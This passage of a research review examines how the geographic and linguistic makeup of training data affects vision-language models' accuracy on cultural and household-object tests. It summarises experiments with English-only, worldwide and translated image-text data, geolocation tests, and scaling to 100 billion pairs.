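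A smaller follow-up on Switzerland tested rewriting separately from translation, and the rewriting still added details such as lederhosen and fondue. The team did not run the experiment for any African country. They used a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, for GPT-Image's rewriting, and a larger one might add different details.

Stereotypes that enter through prompt rewriting may come from unbalanced text, since the language models that do the rewriting learn largely from text. Stepanyan and colleagues found that two language models mentioned American examples far more often than others when a question named no country. If the stereotypes do come from text, a better balance of image-text pairs would not remove them.

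## Whether the amount of data predicts accuracy

Neither the audits of training data nor the tests of model accuracy examine how the number of pictures relates to accuracy. The usual explanation for the accuracy gaps is that models do worse on whatever is rarer in their training data. If so, the number of training pictures from a country should roughly predict a model's accuracy on that country. There is good evidence of such a link for individual objects and some for languages, but very little for countries.

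### Counting concepts

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five training sets, including Conceptual Captions 12M and LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. The concepts came from 27 standard tests and ranged from "goldfish" to "brushing teeth". They counted an image-text pair only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging model found it in the picture. The image check matters because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the picture had no concept in common.

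The team then compared these counts with the results of 10 CLIP models and 24 image generators. CLIP's accuracy rose by about the same number of points with each tenfold increase in examples. This held for every model and training set they plotted. For the generators, the team mainly used an automatic score of how attractive the pictures looked, which is a poor guide to accuracy, though human ratings showed similar trends.

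Models might score well on common concepts only because their training data contains close matches to the test pictures. To check, the team repeated the analysis with models trained without the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests. Accuracy dropped sharply, but the log-linear relation between concept frequency and accuracy remained. It also appeared in models trained on 30 million AI-generated pairs with a different mix of concepts.

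Common things might still be easier to recognise for reasons other than their frequency. Changing how often a model trains on rare things tests this more directly. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that does this with LAION-400M. The resulting model was more accurate on rare ImageNet categories than one that had processed twice as many examples, and it lost almost no accuracy on common ones. This is good evidence that frequency itself matters, at least for ImageNet's categories.

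How often a concept appears in the training data predicts average accuracy across many concepts much better than it predicts accuracy on a single concept. Udandarao and colleagues fitted their trend lines to averages of concepts with similar counts, which hides the variation between individual concepts, and in the sampling study some common categories still scored low. Udandarao's team also tested 40 CLIP models on 290 of the rarest concepts, such as "wormsnake" and "tropical kingbird". Accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, but some of that gap may be because many snakes and birds look alike. The more capable models had smaller gaps.

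Cultural items can be rare in the same way. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of banku, a Ghanaian dumpling. An image generator drew a bank when given only the name, and a man when given the name and "Ghana". It produced a dumpling only when the prompt included the word "dumpling", and even then Ghanaian viewers found the result generic.

### What a hundredth of the pictures would cost

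The log-linear relation can be written as

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of examples)

where b is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. Suppose b is 10, and a model trained on a million pictures of American kitchens recognises 80% of them. A country with a hundredth as many pictures, 10,000, is two tenfold steps behind, so the model would recognise 60% of its kitchens. Doubling that country's pictures would add only 3 points.

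Under the formula, extra pictures also help most where there are few to begin with. Adding 90,000 would raise the smaller country's accuracy by 10 points and the American figure by 0.4. Making the whole collection ten times larger would add 10 points to both and leave the 20-point gap unchanged, because the gap depends on the ratio between the two countries' counts. In the English part of Re-LAION, North America has about 12 times as many place-naming captions as Africa, which would mean a gap of about 11 points at this invented slope.

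The formula may not hold for countries, because Udandarao and colleagues counted examples of concepts such as stoves without separating them by country. A model can learn about New Zealand kitchens from American pictures if the two look alike, so counting only New Zealand pictures would exaggerate the loss of accuracy. American pictures help less with recognizing a charcoal stove.

### Naming the country in a photograph

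If a model's familiarity with a country depends on its training data, that should affect how well it can identify where a picture was taken. OpenAI's researchers built the Country211 test from Flickr photographs with recorded coordinates. In *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used 100 of its pictures for each of 211 countries and territories to test six models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked an open question and two kinds of multiple-choice question, one with four random countries as the wrong options and the other with mostly neighbouring countries. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

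| Country | Open question | Random options | Similar options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 81.2 | 91.8 | 88.9 |
| India | 78.3 | 90.1 | 90.0 |
| Iceland | 69.0 | 89.0 | 82.3 |
| United States | 67.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
| Bhutan | 59.2 | 90.7 | 66.0 |
| Kenya | 56.0 | 88.2 | 88.6 |
| United Kingdom | 50.2 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Canada | 41.5 | 81.2 | 69.4 |
| South Africa | 38.5 | 82.9 | 94.4 |
| Luxembourg | 13.3 | 62.3 | 21.9 |
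| Central African Republic | 0.8 | 50.2 | 16.7 |
| Eswatini | 0.5 | 53.1 | 28.7 |
| All 211 | 25.1 | 75.1 | 61.9 |

Accuracy only loosely tracks a region's likely share of the training data. Models did badly on much of Central Africa, the Caribbean and Central America, as expected if data from those regions is scarce. But South Asia had the highest regional average on the open question, at 49.1%, ahead of North America (41.9%) and Western Europe (30.9%). The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for nearly half of the English captions that name a place, yet models recognised Bhutan, which has under a million people, more often than Canada. Distinctive buildings, dress or scenery probably make up for a small number of pictures.

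Some high scores also come from guessing, which may have inflated the American score in BLEnD-Vis. The models named the United States, India and Brazil too often. Excluding confusions between similar countries, they assigned most misidentified pictures from Africa and rural South America to India. If the models tend to guess the more familiar country, that would also explain why South Africa's score rises when the wrong options are its neighbours, while Eswatini's falls. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that the favoured countries are over-represented in the training data or easier to identify by eye, but they did not measure the data.

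Switching the language of the question between English, Hindi, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish changed average accuracy by less than 2%. Asking in Spanish raised accuracy for Spain but hardly for Latin America, and asking in Portuguese raised it for Brazil but lowered it for Portugal.

Namibia's score of 0% on the open question is almost certainly an error, since models scored at least 83% when given options. The team used standard two-letter country codes as labels, and Namibia's is "NA", which many programs treat as a missing value. The choice of photographs is another weakness. Rege and colleagues cite an estimate that tourists took about 47% of the pictures from under-represented countries in the Flickr collection behind Country211, and tourists tend to photograph what makes a place recognisable.

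*VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,200 Street View images from 111 cities. In a comparison of six countries, the models named the right country for 85.4% of images from the United States, 79.4% from India, 65.0% from Australia and 56.9% from Nigeria. In a wider set of 60 large cities, they named the right city 7 percentage points more often for wealthy cities than for others, and 14 points more often for cities of over 10 million people than for smaller ones.

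Australia is rich and English-speaking, so its low score is unlikely to come from a lack of data alone. The weakest model, LLaVA, identified the country in only 3.3% of Australian pictures and often answered with American cities such as Los Angeles. A place that looks like a well-represented country is harder to name, although its objects are probably easier to recognise.

### The missing comparison

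No published study seems to have correlated each country's measured share of the training data with accuracy for that country. Basu and colleagues measured the shares but didn't test recognition accuracy. Kadiyala and colleagues tested accuracy but guessed at the shares, and Tan and colleagues also attributed regional gaps to training data without measuring how much came from each region. Udandarao and colleagues included Country211 among their tests but pooled its results with those from 16 other tests.

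*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counts country names in LAION-400M's captions and finds that countries with large English-speaking populations are over-represented. CLIP models trained on LAION-400M are public, so researchers could test them on Country211 and GeoDE and compare their accuracy with these counts.

### Counts by language

Comparing languages is a closer test, because researchers can keep the pictures the same and change only the words. *Babel-ImageNet* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2023) translated ImageNet's category names into 100 languages using a multilingual dictionary. It grouped the languages by how many of the 1,000 names the dictionary covered, a rough measure of how much material exists in each language. The table shows zero-shot accuracy in percent.

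| Model | Very low-resource | Low | Middle | High | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION-5B | 13.8 | 23.6 | 41.0 | 52.2 | 77.0 |
| Multilingual SigLIP, trained on WebLI | 17.3 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 56.7 | 75.1 |
| NLLB-SigLIP base | 34.1 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 29.4 | 39.8 |

The first two models learned from web data and do far worse in languages with less material, even though the tests in those languages have fewer categories and are therefore easier. NLLB-SigLIP was instead trained on the same 100,000 captions translated into about 200 languages, and its accuracy is nearly the same across languages other than English. This is consistent with equal data producing equal accuracy, but the easier tests may hide a remaining gap, and the model also started from a text encoder built for translation.

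*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) tested 12 models in 14 languages on pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as an elephant replaced by a giraffe. Accuracy had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with the amount of web text in a language, 0.53 with its number of Wikipedia articles, 0.46 with its similarity to English and 0.37 with its number of native speakers. With so few languages, these differences are too small to show which factor matters most.

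Japanese is a clear exception. It has about 33 times as many pairs as Hindi in Google's crawl of 100 billion. Yet the large version of SigLIP 2, which Google trained on its related WebLI collection, scored 46.0% in Japanese and 61.7% in Hindi. Part of the reason may be how the model splits text into pieces, since the SigLIP 2 models tended to do better in languages that need fewer pieces. Another model, which combines a SigLIP image encoder with a different text encoder, scored nearly as well in Azerbaijani (65.7%) as in English (67.8%), although Azerbaijani has very little web text.

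### Evidence from text-only models

Research on text-only language models gives further reason to doubt that the amount of data alone predicts accuracy. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested eight such models in seven languages on the wars, leaders, monuments and national parks of nine countries. The models often did better on questions about China, India and Japan than on those about Germany or Spain, but worse when asked in Chinese, Hindi and Japanese than in German or Spanish. GPT-4, for example, answered 97% of the national park questions correctly in English and 60% in Chinese.

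Much of a dataset's material about India may be in English, so the amount of Hindi is a poor measure of how much the dataset contains about India. The result is less certain for newer models, because most of the models tested date from 2023 or 2024. The questions about Germany may also have been harder.

Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) made a comparison for text similar to the one that is missing for images. In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, they had the language model OLMo-7B complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures eats and wears, then searched its training text for links between each item and culture. Cultures that appeared more often in the training text had more items specific to them in the answers, while some rarely mentioned cultures had none. The model also gave common items such as T-shirts to most cultures and sometimes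 described Koreans as wearing Japanese kimonos. A culture's results therefore depend partly on how common other cultures are in the data.

Later training can weaken the link between a model's accuracy and the amount of its original data. Developers first train a language model on web text, then on smaller sets of instructions, preferred answers and worked reasoning. *The Culture Funnel* (Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label cultural content in samples from each stage, and found it in 65% of the web texts, 12% of the instructions, 18% of the prompts for preferred answers and 0.8% of the reasoning problems. If later stages narrow a model's cultural range, the amount of original data will overstate how much cultural knowledge the model can use.

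The study measured the data, not any loss of accuracy. Its comparison exaggerates the drop because the team labelled whole web documents but only the prompts from later stages, and a longer text has more chances to mention a culture. The team also sampled most languages equally, which gave smaller languages far more weight than they have on the web.

Findings about text may not carry over to pictures. Nikandrou and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.16 to 0.37) between how well a model describes a cultural item from its name and how well it recognises the item in a picture.

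### Why a correlation could not settle the question

Even if the missing comparison showed a strong correlation, it would not prove that the number of pictures causes the accuracy gap. New Zealand has a higher income than Ethiopia, more web pages per person, more English speakers and kitchens that look more like American ones. Any of these could raise a model's score. Income affects what a home contains and how well lit it is, web pages supply text as well as pictures, and most tests use English labels.

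Statistical adjustment helps little when the possible causes are so closely linked. Basu and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.82 between a country's number of captions and its GDP. Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The correlation between captions and accuracy that remains after adjusting for GDP is

(0.6 − 0.6 × 0.82) ÷ √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.82²)) ≈ 0.24

The link between GDP and accuracy, adjusted for captions, is also 0.24, so the calculation cannot show which matters, GDP or captions. With only the 19 countries in GeoDE, a value that small could easily arise by chance.

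Countries where these factors diverge are more informative. India has low incomes but many English-language pages, Japan is rich but uses little English, and Australia resembles the United States. There are too few such countries to separate four or five causes, and each has its own peculiarities. Experiments that change only the training data avoid this problem.

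## Experiments that add non-English data

Suppose researchers train two models with the same design for the same length of time, one on English image-text pairs and the other on pairs in many languages. Both models then label the same photographs of kitchens in Ethiopia and New Zealand. The Ethiopian kitchens may be darker and the labels fit them badly, but that applies to both models, so any difference between their scores must come from the training data or from chance. Repeating each training run from a different random starting point shows how large a difference chance can produce.

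Adding non-English pairs to the training data changes several things at once. The images come from other places, and the captions describe other subjects. If the amount of training is fixed, the model also processes fewer English pairs. An experiment that adds non-English pairs measures the combined effect of these changes, and experiments that handle the side effects differently can reach opposite results.

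### English-only and worldwide training data

Pouget and colleagues trained nine SigLIP models, three on each of their versions of WebLI (English-only, worldwide and translated worldwide). Each model processed 10 billion image-text pairs. The researchers tested the models on Dollar Street, GeoDE and a set of 1,542 pictures of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. They also used MaRVL, for which native speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish chose the concepts and pictures. They used COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, to test whether the models could match pictures with their captions. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

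| Test | English-only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
| MaRVL concepts | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |
| COCO, finding the picture | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 |

The differences between the English-only and translated versions are statistically significant in every row. Accuracy on landmarks improved most, by 5.6 points, or about 87 more pictures labelled correctly. The English-only models tended to mistake foreign landmarks for similar ones in English-speaking countries. For example, they labelled the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower, and São Paulo's cathedral as a basilica in Montreal.

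Accuracy on household objects improved much less. Untranslated worldwide data raised accuracy on Dollar Street by 0.3 points, which is within the margin of error, while the translated version raised it by 1.4 points. Both versions used the same pictures, so most of the gain depended on having English captions. This makes sense because the test's labels are in English, and a model that has learned to connect a Turkish stove with "odun sobası" does not necessarily connect it with "stove".

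The accuracy gap between poorer and richer homes changed more than average accuracy, which rose only slightly. The English-only models recognised 29.9% of the objects in homes with incomes of up to $200 a month and 62.4% of those in the richest homes, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated worldwide data, the gap was 27.4 points. Some of the narrowing may have come from losses in richer homes, since accuracy fell for photographs from North America and Europe while it rose for those from Africa and South America. The remaining gap, about five-sixths of the original, could come from poor labels and dark rooms, or from the worldwide data itself, which still contains far more pictures from some countries than from others.

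On MaRVL, accuracy rose for the Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese concepts but stayed about the same for the Tamil and Swahili ones. Removing the English filter adds whatever non-English data the web contains, which may include very little from East Africa or southern India.

### Few-shot geolocation

All of these tests depend partly on the text encoder. To test the image encoder alone, Pouget and colleagues introduced few-shot geolocation. They used the trained encoder to convert up to 25 photographs from each country into lists of 768 numbers. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the country from those numbers and applied it to new photographs. The encoder did not change, and the test used no captions or object names. The table shows accuracy in percent.

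| Test | English-only | Worldwide | Worldwide, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoDE, country | 23.2 | 37.1 | 36.5 |
| GeoDE, region | 38.9 | 49.6 | 50.4 |
| Crossmodal-3600, country | 26.0 | 34.8 | 33.9 |
| Dollar Street, country | 24.4 | 30.1 | 29.2 |

The differences are much larger than on the naming tests, and translation hardly matters. The image encoder had therefore learned a good deal about how places differ, even from the untranslated worldwide data. This was not visible in the Dollar Street results, probably because the model had not linked what it learned to English words.

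An encoder could learn to tell Egyptian from Nigerian photographs by floor tiles, electrical sockets or writing on packets without getting any better at identifying a stove. On GeoDE, accuracy at naming the country rose by 13 points, while accuracy at naming the object rose by one. Object accuracy had little room to improve, since even the English-only models named nearly 92% of the objects correctly.

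The same contrast appears in Crossmodal-3600, which has 100 pictures from each of 36 language areas, with captions by native speakers. When Pouget and colleagues used it to match pictures with English captions, they found no significant difference between the three kinds of model. They suggest that tourists took most of the non-Western pictures, and note that 12 of the 100 from the Arab world show cars. Yet training on worldwide data improved geolocation on the same pictures by 8 to 9 points, so the pictures must contain regional detail. Matching "a red car on a street" to the right photograph does not require that detail, so a test with captions in 36 languages can still be a poor test of cultural knowledge.

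### The cost on ImageNet and COCO

Worldwide data lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 3.6 points without translation and by 2.1 points with it. The losses on COCO were around 5 points with translation. Google researchers had reported a similar loss in *CLIPPO* (2022), where switching a model's training from English to multilingual WebLI pairs lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 62.8% to 59.0%.

Training on worldwide data also lowered accuracy on Dollar Street photographs from North America and Europe. This suggests that the loss on ImageNet and COCO was not just a result of those tests containing mostly Western pictures. With a fixed amount of training, accuracy improved in some places and fell somewhat in others.

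The loss of accuracy on benchmarks such as ImageNet and COCO depends on how developers select and order the data. In a smaller comparison, Pouget and colleagues used a quality filter trained on worldwide data to remove about 60% of the pairs, then trained one model on English-only data and one on translated data, with a billion pairs each. The model trained on translated data was 2.2 points better on Dollar Street and only 0.6 points worse on ImageNet, but it was still 3 to 4 points worse on COCO.

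The team also tried switching from one kind of data to the other partway through training, or mixing the two throughout. In the next table, "Worldwide" means the translated version. The total amount of training is the same in every row.

| Training | Landmarks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| English-only | 43.8 | 70.4 |
| Worldwide, then English for the last sixth | 45.9 | 70.3 |
| English, then worldwide for the last sixth | 46.2 | 68.5 |
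| English, then worldwide for the last third | 49.2 | 68.4 |
| Worldwide only | 49.5 | 68.2 |
| Mixed throughout, 5 parts English-only to 1 part worldwide | 46.4 | 70.3 |
| Mixed throughout, equal parts | 48.3 | 69.7 |

Training on worldwide data first and then on English data gave nearly the same ImageNet accuracy as English-only training and kept about 2 points of the gain on landmarks. The reverse order gave almost the same landmark accuracy but was nearly 2 points worse on ImageNet.

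Pouget and colleagues conclude that models trained first on English data never quite match models trained only on worldwide data in cultural tests. The landmark results support this only when the switch to worldwide data comes late in training. When worldwide data made up the last third of training, landmark accuracy came within 0.3 points of the worldwide-only models, a difference of about four pictures. The data used last seems to have the most influence.

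Mixing the data throughout training worked at least as well as switching. An equal mix gained 4.5 points on landmarks and lost 0.7 on ImageNet, a trade-off many developers would probably accept. But a developer who already has a worldwide model can add a short English stage for less than a tenth of the cost of training a new model on a mixture.

### Translating before filtering

Nguyen and colleagues also used their translated DataComp captions to check whether non-English data could improve results on English tests. Translating the captions before filtering cut the share of originally English captions in the highest-scoring fifth of the pool from 58% to 43% and replaced about a third of the selected pictures.

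They then trained each CLIP model from scratch on 128 million examples, repeating image-text pairs as needed to reach that total. The GeoDE column gives each model's accuracy in the region where it did worst.

| Training set | Different pictures | ImageNet | GeoDE, worst region | Average of 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best pairs with English captions | 16.0 million | 28.3 | 66.6 | 32.7 |
| Best pairs by original caption | 25.6 million | 31.6 | 68.8 | 35.0 |
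| The same pairs, with captions translated | 25.6 million | 30.4 | 66.8 | 33.1 |
| Best pairs by translated caption | 25.6 million | 32.9 | 70.9 | 35.9 |
| Both selections together | 34.2 million | 33.6 | 72.5 | 36.1 |

The best training set combined the pictures selected by original caption with those selected by translated caption. Pictures in both selections appeared twice, once with each caption. This combination raised accuracy in the worst-scoring region from 68.8% to 72.5%. Selecting by translated caption alone accounted for 2.1 of those 3.7 points. A set of the same total size selected only by original caption scored 66.9%, so the combined set's larger size does not explain the rest of the gain.

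Replacing the captions with translations, while keeping the pictures chosen by their original captions, lowered every score in the table. The benefit came from filtering again after translation, which let in accurate non-English pairs that the filter had previously scored too low.

Selecting the top 30% of the data by translated rather than original caption raised accuracy on GeoDE by 5.5 points for Africa, the largest gain of any region. Europe had the second-largest gain, although critics of English-only data usually regard it as well served. African languages made up only a small fraction of either set, so African pictures alone do not easily explain these results. More varied data may have helped the model recognise objects everywhere, and Africa may have had more room for improvement.

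When Nguyen and colleagues trained some models for ten times as long, the gain on ImageNet from combining the two selections grew from 2.0 to 4.2 points, while the gain in GeoDE's worst region stayed about the same, at 3.4 points. They report no repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

Adding languages does not supply information that captions omit in every language. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) tested a model that Nguyen and colleagues trained with translated captions on reasoning that captions rarely spell out, such as negation and the order of events. The model did worse than one trained on LAION's English captions. The LAION model learned from a far larger collection, so the comparison is not a fair test of language, but there is no sign in these results that translated captions fill the gaps.

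### Why the results for ImageNet differ

Pouget and colleagues' experiment and Nguyen and colleagues' disagree on how English-only data compares with worldwide data. English-only training gave the best ImageNet result in the first and the worst in the second. Both found that translated worldwide data beat untranslated worldwide data, by 1.4 points in one experiment and 1.3 in the other, although the 1.3-point gain also includes the effect of filtering the data again.

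The likely explanation is that non-English data raises accuracy on ImageNet when good English pairs are running out, but lowers it when it replaces them. Nguyen and colleagues worked with a fixed pool that had only about 40 million English captions, many of them poor matches for their pictures. Their best English-only set kept the top 40% of these, or 16 million pairs, and the model went through each pair eight times. Accuracy on ImageNet was 28.3% with this set, 26.0% with 8 million pairs and 27.7% with 20 million, which suggests that the pool had few good English pairs left to add. Pouget and colleagues used WebLI, whose English part alone probably contains billions of pairs, so each non-English pair mostly replaced an English pair that the model had not yet seen.

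A later experiment by Meta supports this explanation. In *MetaCLIP 2*, Chuang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected a worldwide dataset in which 44% of the captions were English, then trained large models on all or parts of it without translating anything. One worldwide model processed the same total number of image-text pairs as the English-only model. Another processed 2.3 times as many, which kept the number of English pairs about the same as for the English-only model.

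| Training data | Pairs processed | ImageNet | Landmarks | Dollar Street | GeoDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-only | 13 billion | 80.4 | 52.8 | 37.2 | 93.4 |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 79.5 | 65.8 | 37.2 | 94.3 |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 81.3 | 69.0 | 37.9 | 93.4 |
| Non-English only | 17 billion | 71.4 | 68.6 | 35.7 | 91.7 |

Replacing English pairs with non-English ones lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.9 points, while adding non-English pairs to the English ones raised it by 0.9. The model trained on both needed more than twice as much computing. In a smaller version of the model, the same addition lowered ImageNet accuracy from 79.5% to 78.8%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model lacked the capacity to learn from the extra data.

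Poor selection can also cause part of the loss. Chuang and colleagues used word lists to choose pairs and limited how many captions each common word could contribute. A small worldwide model scored 61.1% on ImageNet when every language used the English limit. It scored 64.7% when the limit was adjusted to the amount of data in each language, still below the English-only model's 67.5%.

The experiment also replicates the gain on landmarks, which is 13 points with the amount of training held constant, compared with 2.4 for Pouget and colleagues' untranslated data. The larger gain may be partly due to the word lists, which include the titles of Wikipedia articles in each language, many of them names of landmarks. Accuracy on household objects again hardly changed. The Dollar Street scores are lower than Pouget and colleagues', presumably because the labels or scoring differed, so only comparisons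 within the table are meaningful. In both experiments, training on untranslated worldwide data improved models' ability to name famous foreign buildings but did little to improve their average accuracy on household objects with English labels.

### What translation loses

Translating foreign captions makes them useful for English tests but loses some of their content. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' examples, the translation model left the Romanian word for oak untranslated in an advertisement for a white and oak bed, producing "white + stejar". Even a fluent translation can lose information. If the Japanese "kiji" becomes "pheasant", the training set keeps the picture of the bird but loses the name a Japanese user would type. A model trained only on English and translated captions also has little chance to learn other languages. In Pouget and colleagues' experiment, the untranslated version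 worked best with non-English captions.

The translated captions contain information that the pictures alone do not. Nguyen and colleagues kept the pictures selected by translated caption but replaced the captions with ones written by another AI model, BLIP-2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 32.9% to 28.3%, and worst-region accuracy on GeoDE fell from 70.9% to 69.6%. BLIP-2 was trained on few non-English pairs, so the drops may only mean that it described unfamiliar objects badly. The GeoDE result was still slightly above the 68.8% for pictures selected and captioned with the original text, so the new pictures may have helped even with poorer captions. Testing this would have required BLIP-2 captions for both sets of pictures.

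Some developers instead translate English captions into the language they want a model to learn. Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) tested this for Japanese in *WAON*, comparing Re-LAION's English captions, translated into Japanese, with captions that people originally wrote in Japanese. The original Japanese captions came from Re-LAION and from WAON, a new collection of 155 million image-text pairs from Japanese web pages. The team filtered all three sources with the same model, took 10 million pairs from each, and used them to continue training two existing models. Their test of Japanese culture covers 374 subjects, including food and festivals.

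| Extra training data | SigLIP 2, Japanese culture | CLIP, Japanese culture | CLIP, ImageNet with Japanese labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Translated from English | 85.7 | 40.1 | 29.0 |
| Re-LAION, originally Japanese | 90.6 | 65.2 | 19.7 |
| WAON, originally Japanese | 91.6 | 70.2 | 23.2 |

All the added captions were in Japanese, so the language of the captions cannot explain the differences. OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned almost no Japanese, did 25 to 30 points better on Japanese culture with original pairs than with translated ones. SigLIP 2, which had already been trained on worldwide data, got slightly worse with the translated pairs. On ImageNet, CLIP did better with the translated pairs. Each kind of data worked best on pictures like its own. Pouget and colleagues found the same trade-off, but here it appeared within one language.

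Sugiura and colleagues also counted how many captions named each of their test subjects. The median was 67 captions in the translated set, 608 in WAON and 820 in the Japanese part of Re-LAION. That fits the earlier evidence that models learn common concepts better than rare ones. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results, though, because WAON gave better results on this test than Re-LAION with fewer mentions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the pictures from that of the wording, because a translator may use a different Japanese word from the one in the test. And Japanese has an unusually large number of web pages, unlike Swahili or Tamil.

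Where regional data is scarce, it may need to be combined with general data. *SEA-CLIP-Tiny* (2026) trained a small model for South-East Asian languages on several data mixtures and got its best regional results by combining general and regional sources. Training only on a Wikipedia-based set improved matching on that set, but the gains carried over weakly to the wider regional tests.

### Models that generate text

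All of these experiments used contrastive models, whereas an assistant that answers questions about a photograph also contains a large language model. Researchers have started to vary the training data of such assistants, but they have mainly changed the language of the text.

In *See It from My Perspective*, Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) connected CLIP's image encoder to two language models of the same size. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, and Baichuan 2 on a balanced mix of English and Chinese. They trained versions of each model on English captions, Chinese captions, or an equal mix of the two, using the same images throughout. They measured Western bias by dividing accuracy on Western examples by accuracy on East Asian ones, so a ratio of 1 means equal accuracy.

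When the questions were in Chinese, the ratio between English-speaking countries and China was 1.50 with Llama 2 and 1.17 with Baichuan 2. Replacing monolingual captions with bilingual ones made no consistent difference on factual tasks. The researchers conclude that bias has to be addressed early, in the language model's training text.

This comparison is less controlled than the contrastive experiments. Llama 2 and Baichuan 2 come from different companies and differ in more than their mix of languages. The Western and Chinese questions also came from two separate tests, so a ratio of 1.50 may be partly due to the Chinese questions being harder. The drop from 1.50 to 1.17 is better evidence than either figure alone. The Chinese captions were translations attached to the same pictures, which came from English-language collections, so the experiment could not test whether adding pictures from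 China would help.

In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models*, Baiamonte, Fano and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rewrite captions and questions in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, then trained three systems on either English or multilingual text. On MMBench, a general multiple-choice test about pictures, multilingual training raised average accuracy in the four other languages by 0.7 to 1.5 points, and English accuracy stayed within half a point. Results on other tests were more mixed. One system gained more than 5 points on English questions about diagrams, while another lost 2.6 on an English test of whether models report objects that are not there. The tests were translations of standard English ones and did not measure cultural knowledge.

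The contrastive results are still relevant to assistants, because many assistants use a contrastive model as their image encoder and cannot recover details that the encoder discards. Researchers could test this directly by connecting the same language model to Pouget and colleagues' English-only and worldwide encoders and asking both systems the same questions about culture. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

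## Experiments with more data and rebalanced languages

Languages such as Swahili and Telugu remain rare in the training data even when developers don't filter for English. Developers can collect far more image-text pairs, so that even a tiny share amounts to millions of pictures. They can also train more often on rare languages and concepts, or pay people to photograph what is missing. Each approach improves some scores, but none has much improved the recognition of objects in the poorest homes.

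### One, ten and a hundred billion pairs

Wang and colleagues drew random samples of 1 billion and 10 billion pairs from their crawl of 100 billion, then trained SigLIP models of three sizes on each sample and on the full crawl. Every model processed 100 billion examples, which meant 100 passes through the smallest sample or one pass through the full crawl. Because the amount of computing was the same for each dataset, any difference in accuracy comes from the number of distinct pairs. The table shows the largest model's accuracy in percent.

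| Test | 1 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| COCO, finding the caption | 51.4 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| GeoDE, naming the object | 94.0 | 95.1 | 95.2 |
| Landmarks | 52.0 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Dollar Street, placing the photograph | 35.4 | 40.9 | 46.3 |
| GeoDE, placing it in a country | 43.1 | 49.8 | 52.4 |
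| GeoDE, placing it in a region | 45.4 | 52.4 | 55.3 |

On the standard tests, which mostly use Western pictures, Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between training on 10 billion pairs and training on 100 billion (p = 0.9). On the six cultural tests in the lower part of the table, the improvement was significant (p = 0.002). The largest change was in few-shot geolocation on Dollar Street, where the error rate fell from 59.1% to 53.7%.

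About four-fifths of the average cultural gain came from the three geolocation tests. Accuracy at naming Dollar Street objects rose by only 1.2 points in the largest model and fell by 0.9 points in the middle-sized one. As in Pouget and colleagues' experiment, getting better at telling places apart hardly helped with naming household objects.

More training would probably not change that. For each model and collection, the team fitted the curve

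error = α × x^(−c) + ε

where x is the number of examples processed, α and c describe how quickly the error falls, and ε is the error that would remain after unlimited training. For placing Dollar Street photographs, the estimate of ε drops from 56.4% with 10 billion pairs to 52.5% with 100 billion. For naming the objects, it is about 44% with all three collections. These are extrapolations, but a floor that does not move suggests that something other than the number of pictures limits the score. The labels may be partly responsible, since the team matched 96 Dollar Street topics to ImageNet categories.

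The team also connected the middle-sized encoders to a language model to make PaliGemma assistants, which answer questions and write captions. Average scores on about 40 tests were 75.1 with the encoder trained on 1 billion pairs, 73.7 with 10 billion and 75.3 with 100 billion. On MaRVL, one of the few tests about culture, the scores were 76.7, 76.2 and 76.6, so the better geolocation did not lead to better answers to this kind of question.

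### Larger gains for smaller languages

Wang and colleagues tested accuracy across languages on Crossmodal-3600, matching images to captions and captions to images. Increasing the training data from 10 billion to 100 billion image-text pairs raised the largest model's average accuracy by 2.8 points in the seven low-resource languages and by 1.3 points in the high-resource ones. The smallest model gained 1.1 points in the low-resource languages and nothing in the high-resource ones.

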